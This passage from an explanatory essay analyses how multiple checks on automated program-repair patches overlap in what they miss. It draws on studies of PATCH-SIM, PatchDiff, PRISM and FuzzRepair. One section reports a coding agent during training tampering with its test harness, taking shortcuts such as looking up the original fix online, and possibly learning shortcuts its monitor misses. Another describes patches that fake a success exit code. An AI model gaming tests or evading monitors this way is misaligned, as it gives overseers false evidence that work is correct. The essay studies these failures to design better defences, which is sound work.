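| 3 | 1.46 | 0.8 | 64.6% | 5.4 | 21.3% |
| 4 | 1.31 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 5.1 | 20.6% |

If the checks miss incorrect patches independently, most patches that pass all four are correct. But when every check misses the same five incorrect patches, the correct share of accepted patches never gets much above a fifth, and adding the fourth check lowers it slightly. The correlation between any two checks in this second case is only about 0.2, so a low correlation between pairs is weak evidence that most patches passing all four are correct.

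### Do separate authors make separate mistakes?

An old experiment on N-version programming suggests that independence is hard to achieve. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system compares the versions' outputs. This protects against a mistake only if the versions don't all contain it.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. After each version passed an acceptance test of 200 typical inputs, the researchers ran it on a million more. The versions were very reliable individually, but two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. Knight and Leveson concluded that any estimate of the reliability of multi-version programming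 has to allow for dependent errors.

A second version is still useful, since a joint miss rate of 12% is better than 20%. A later study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, treats the degree of independence as determining how much redundancy helps.

Knight and Leveson studied shared mistakes in programs, but a patch and its test could share a mistake too. Suppose a tester believes that century years are never leap years. The tester will write an assertion that 2000 is not a leap year, which accepts patch B and rejects patch C. A second tester with the same belief would not catch the mistake, and neither would a language model that made the same mistake when writing patch B and then wrote the test. Wu and colleagues warn that using models with different names is weak evidence of independence, because the models may share training sources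 or interpretations.

Independence is also hard to confirm by experiment. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Confirming it for patches is easier but still difficult. Two independent checks that each miss 1% of wrong patches would together miss 1 in 10,000. To show with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is this low, researchers would have to run both checks on about 30,000 patches known to be wrong and find none that got past both. The large PraPR collection, which exposed the weaknesses of PATCH-SIM and other checkers, has 1,905 such patches.

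### Overlap in real patches

For less demanding checks, a hundred or so wrong patches can give a rough idea of the overlap. For example, Xiong and colleagues applied both PATCH-SIM and the anti-patterns of Tan and colleagues to the same 139 patches, of which 110 were wrong. PATCH-SIM missed 48 of the wrong patches and the anti-patterns missed 83. The anti-patterns caught 14 of the 48 that PATCH-SIM missed, so 34 got past both. If the misses were independent, about 36 would have got past both, so the correlation is close to zero.

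PATCH-SIM and the anti-patterns together would have accepted 28 correct patches and 34 wrong ones, so 45% of the accepted patches would have been correct. The share is 38% with PATCH-SIM alone, 25% with the anti-patterns alone, and 21% with neither. This is fairly good evidence that a rule about the form of an edit and a check on how the program runs can complement each other. But these figures come from applying the rules to finished patches. During a search, the tool can move on to another wrong patch after one is rejected.

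*Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) makes a smaller comparison, between PATCH-SIM and random tests that take their expected outputs from the developers' fixes. Of 20 overfitting patches, the random tests caught 18 and PATCH-SIM caught 10, including the two that the random tests missed. If the two methods missed patches independently, we would expect about one patch to get past both, so finding none means little.

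*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) is the most informative study of patches written with language models. It audits 877 SWE-bench Verified patches from three systems. The benchmark had accepted these patches after running only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed each issue, but the developers' full set of tests showed that 68 were wrong.

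Wang and colleagues also built a second check, PatchDiff. It gives a language model the patch, the developers' fix and the relevant code, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one version and fails with the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times on both versions and keeps it only if one version passes every time and the other fails at least once.

One of their examples comes from SymPy, a mathematics library, which wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when the `evaluate` setting was off. The patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off, so SymPy then accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. The benchmark's tests included no such point, but PatchDiff produced a test that did.

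PatchDiff found differences from the developers' fix in 260 of the 877 patches. The developers' tests had caught 68 of the 877, including 45 of these 260. If the two checks were unrelated, both would flag about 20 patches (68 × 260 ÷ 877). The larger overlap isn't a weakness in itself, because two useful checks should both flag wrong patches more often than correct ones. Defence in depth depends on how many wrong patches both checks miss, and nobody knows exactly which of the 877 are wrong.

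Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51, mostly because the issue descriptions did not specify the disputed behaviour. Eleven of the 22 incorrect patches had passed the developers' full test suite.

As a rough estimate, both checks missed about 18 wrong patches, assuming that their misses were independent. PatchDiff alone flagged 215 patches. The sample contained 66 of them, 11 of which were incorrect, and the same rate across all 215 would give about 36 wrong patches. Both checks caught another 45, and the developers' tests alone caught 23, for a total of about 104. PatchDiff therefore missed 23 of the 68 wrong patches that the developers' tests caught. If it missed the same share of those that the developers' tests let through, it missed about 18 in addition to the 36 it caught. The estimate would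 be higher if the misses were positively correlated or if any of the uncertain patches were incorrect.

The same sample gives some idea of what a restriction might add. In 21 of the 77 patches, the difference came from an extra change with no counterpart in the developers' fix, and faulty extra changes accounted for 8 of the 22 incorrect patches. A rule against extra changes might therefore have removed 8 wrong patches, along with about 13 that nobody had shown to be wrong, so it isn't clear that the rule would be worthwhile. The rule would also be hard to apply before a fix exists, because Wang and colleagues identified the extra changes by comparing each patch with the developers' fix. PatchDiff needs that fix for comparison too.

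### Filters that lose the right patch

Combining checks can remove many wrong patches and still leave a team with fewer repaired bugs. Song and Oh (2025) measured this in *Enhancing APR with PRISM*, using ranked lists of patches from ten repair tools. Their filter, PRISM, looks for signs of how a patch changes the program's behaviour, but doesn't run the program. They trained it to favour keeping correct patches.

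Wu and colleagues report that the top-ranked patch was correct in 176 cases without a filter, 127 with PATCH-SIM and 185 with PRISM, where a case is one tool working on one bug. A filter gains a case when it removes a wrong patch ranked above a correct one, and loses a case when it rejects a correct patch in first place and a wrong one moves up. PRISM also reduced the number of patches someone would have to read before reaching the first correct one, from 609 to 537 across the tools.

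The gain from PRISM is small, and its creators measured it themselves. The loss under PATCH-SIM is much larger, at over a quarter of the correct first patches. *Attention* (2022) found that PATCH-SIM rejected 37% of 175 fixes written by the programs' own developers, often because the fix changed several conditions and so altered the paths of passing tests. Xiong and colleagues had found that it rejected 8% of fixes from the same benchmark.

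These results suggest that the two remedies can affect each other's false rejections. PATCH-SIM is safer with small edits, so limiting a tool to small edits would probably reduce the number of correct patches PATCH-SIM rejects. But the tool could then no longer make the larger repairs that some bugs need, and measuring PATCH-SIM only on the remaining small patches would not show that loss.

A correct patch can also pass every check and still go unread. *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair* (2021) reports a survey in which 72% of participants preferred to review no more than five patches. The same study tested Fix2Fit, a tool that discards patches that crash on generated inputs. For one libtiff bug, Fix2Fit produced the correct patch but ranked it below tenth.

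### Searching for patches and tests together

*Program Repair by Fuzzing over Patch and Input Space* (Zhang, Shariffdeen and colleagues, 2023) presents FuzzRepair, a tool that combines the search for patches with a search for tests that expose faulty ones. It uses fuzzing, which finds faults by running software on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs. FuzzRepair alternates between two fuzzers, one that alters patches and one that alters inputs.

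1. The patch fuzzer changes candidate patches until it has enough that pass all the current tests.
2. The input fuzzer looks for inputs that make any of those patched programs crash.
3. Each such input removes the patches that fail on it and joins the tests that later patches must pass.
4. When too few patches remain, the patch fuzzer starts again.

A second check compares each patched program with the original. The two should behave the same way on any input that didn't crash the original. A patch could violate this by always dividing by 1 to avoid a division by zero. The program would no longer crash, but it would give different answers on inputs that used to work.

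The two checks caught different patches. On average, the crash check eliminated 777 patches per vulnerability, and the comparison with the original eliminated another 2,237. Three bugs in coreutils, a collection of tools, account for three-quarters of the second figure, and the crash check eliminated no patches for those bugs.

Within an hour, FuzzRepair produced plausible patches for 41 of 43 security vulnerabilities (the other two could not be reproduced), and the next best tool managed 35. But Zhang and colleagues didn't count how many of the patches were correct, and they say overfitting can't be eliminated without a precise specification. FuzzRepair's lead is probably due largely to speed. It interprets only the changed line instead of recompiling the program, so it tries about 240 patches a second, compared with about seven for Prophet.

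FuzzRepair strengthens the oracle but searches more places in the program than most tools do, so it also doesn't combine the two remedies in the usual sense. Since every new test goes back into the search, passing those tests is no longer independent evidence that a patch is correct.

### Which protection deserves the credit?

*The Verification Horizon* describes three protections the Qwen Team used when it trained a coding agent on test results. The team hardened the agent's environment by deleting later changes from each project's history, where the agent might find the real fix, and by cutting off the network for tasks that didn't need it. It used a language-model judge to filter out tasks with unclear instructions or tests that didn't match them. It also ran a monitor that read the record of each attempt and penalised the agent for suspicious steps, such as opening the original fix online.

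These protections address different causes of failure. Hardening restricts what the agent can do, and filtering improves the match between the tests and the task. The monitor checks how the agent arrived at a patch, which neither the tests nor a rule about edits can do.

The fall in tasks resolved through shortcuts, from 28.57% to 0.56%, is evidence for the monitor rather than for the whole combination, because the comparison varied only the monitor. The team tested the filter separately, on another version of the model, where it improved results on two of three benchmarks and made little difference on the third.

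Nobody compared hardened and unhardened environments. In the hardened ones, 41% of attempts that tampered with the test harness passed, compared with 60% of all attempts. We would expect this gap if hardening had made tampering useless, but also if agents had tampered mostly on tasks they couldn't solve.

Even the monitor's contribution is uncertain, because an attempt counts as a shortcut only if the monitor flags it. Training penalised the agent for flagged attempts, so the agent could have either given up shortcuts or found others that the monitor doesn't recognise. The team tried to limit the second possibility by regularly reviewing attempts and adding new patterns to the monitor's list.

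The total pass rate, counting passes with and without shortcuts, fell from 68.79% to 61.09%, so some passes disappeared. The rise in passes that the monitor didn't flag may reflect solutions without shortcuts or shortcuts it missed, and the monitor's figures can't distinguish the two.

### What the layers must not share

The arithmetic is better when the checks fail for different reasons, and the four variants of Goodhart's law offer one way to choose such checks, though this too is an inference. If literal years are already banned, another rule against odd-looking code would probably overlap with that ban and would miss patch B, which looks ordinary. A test for the year 2000 would add more protection. Patch E ends the process with a success code, so it gets past both the ban and the test if the harness trusts that code. Catching it requires a separate harness. If a patch's author has read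 the tests, adding a hidden test helps more than adding another visible one.

The checks also need separate sources of judgement. Two testers who work from the faulty program, or from the same misreading of the issue, are likely to catch little more than one would. A tester who works from the written requirement before seeing any patch is in a better position. Wu and colleagues point out that an assertion settled before the patch exists is different evidence from one revised afterwards to fit the patch.

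All the checks may still depend on one harness. Patches that can determine their own test results behave like the five in the table that no check catches, so protecting the harness is the most urgent measure where a patch could interfere with it. It is also among the measures that take the least work, since nobody has to work out new expected answers.

### One look at the final check

The final check must not be part of the search. Suppose the check misses 20% of wrong patches, and the tool's search space contains no correct patch for the bug. If the tool submits one patch and stops, the team has a 20% chance of accepting a wrong patch. If the tool tries again after every rejection, and the misses are independent, the chance rises to 67% after five tries.

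Wu and colleagues classify a hidden test as visible to the search if its verdict guides the choice of patch, even if its content stays hidden. A team can still use tests to guide the repair, as FuzzRepair does, but it then needs separate tests that it runs only once, at the end. If the patch fails those, the team can either return no patch or continue the repair and find a new final check.

### How many correct patches a team can afford to lose

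Each new check discards some correct patches, and it removes fewer wrong ones than the check before it because fewer remain. In the table's independent case, the second check removes 16 wrong patches and about 0.2 correct ones, while the fourth removes about 0.6 wrong ones and 0.15 correct ones. Where every check misses the same five wrong patches, the fourth removes only about two wrong patches for every correct one.

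That last check lowers the share of accepted patches that are correct, but it is still worth having if accepting a wrong patch does more than half as much harm as losing a correct one. In a library that handles files from strangers, a wrong patch can reopen a security hole, while losing a correct patch usually means a programmer has to write the fix. If a programmer reads every patch carefully anyway, a wrong one may waste only a few minutes, and the team would do better to drop the check.
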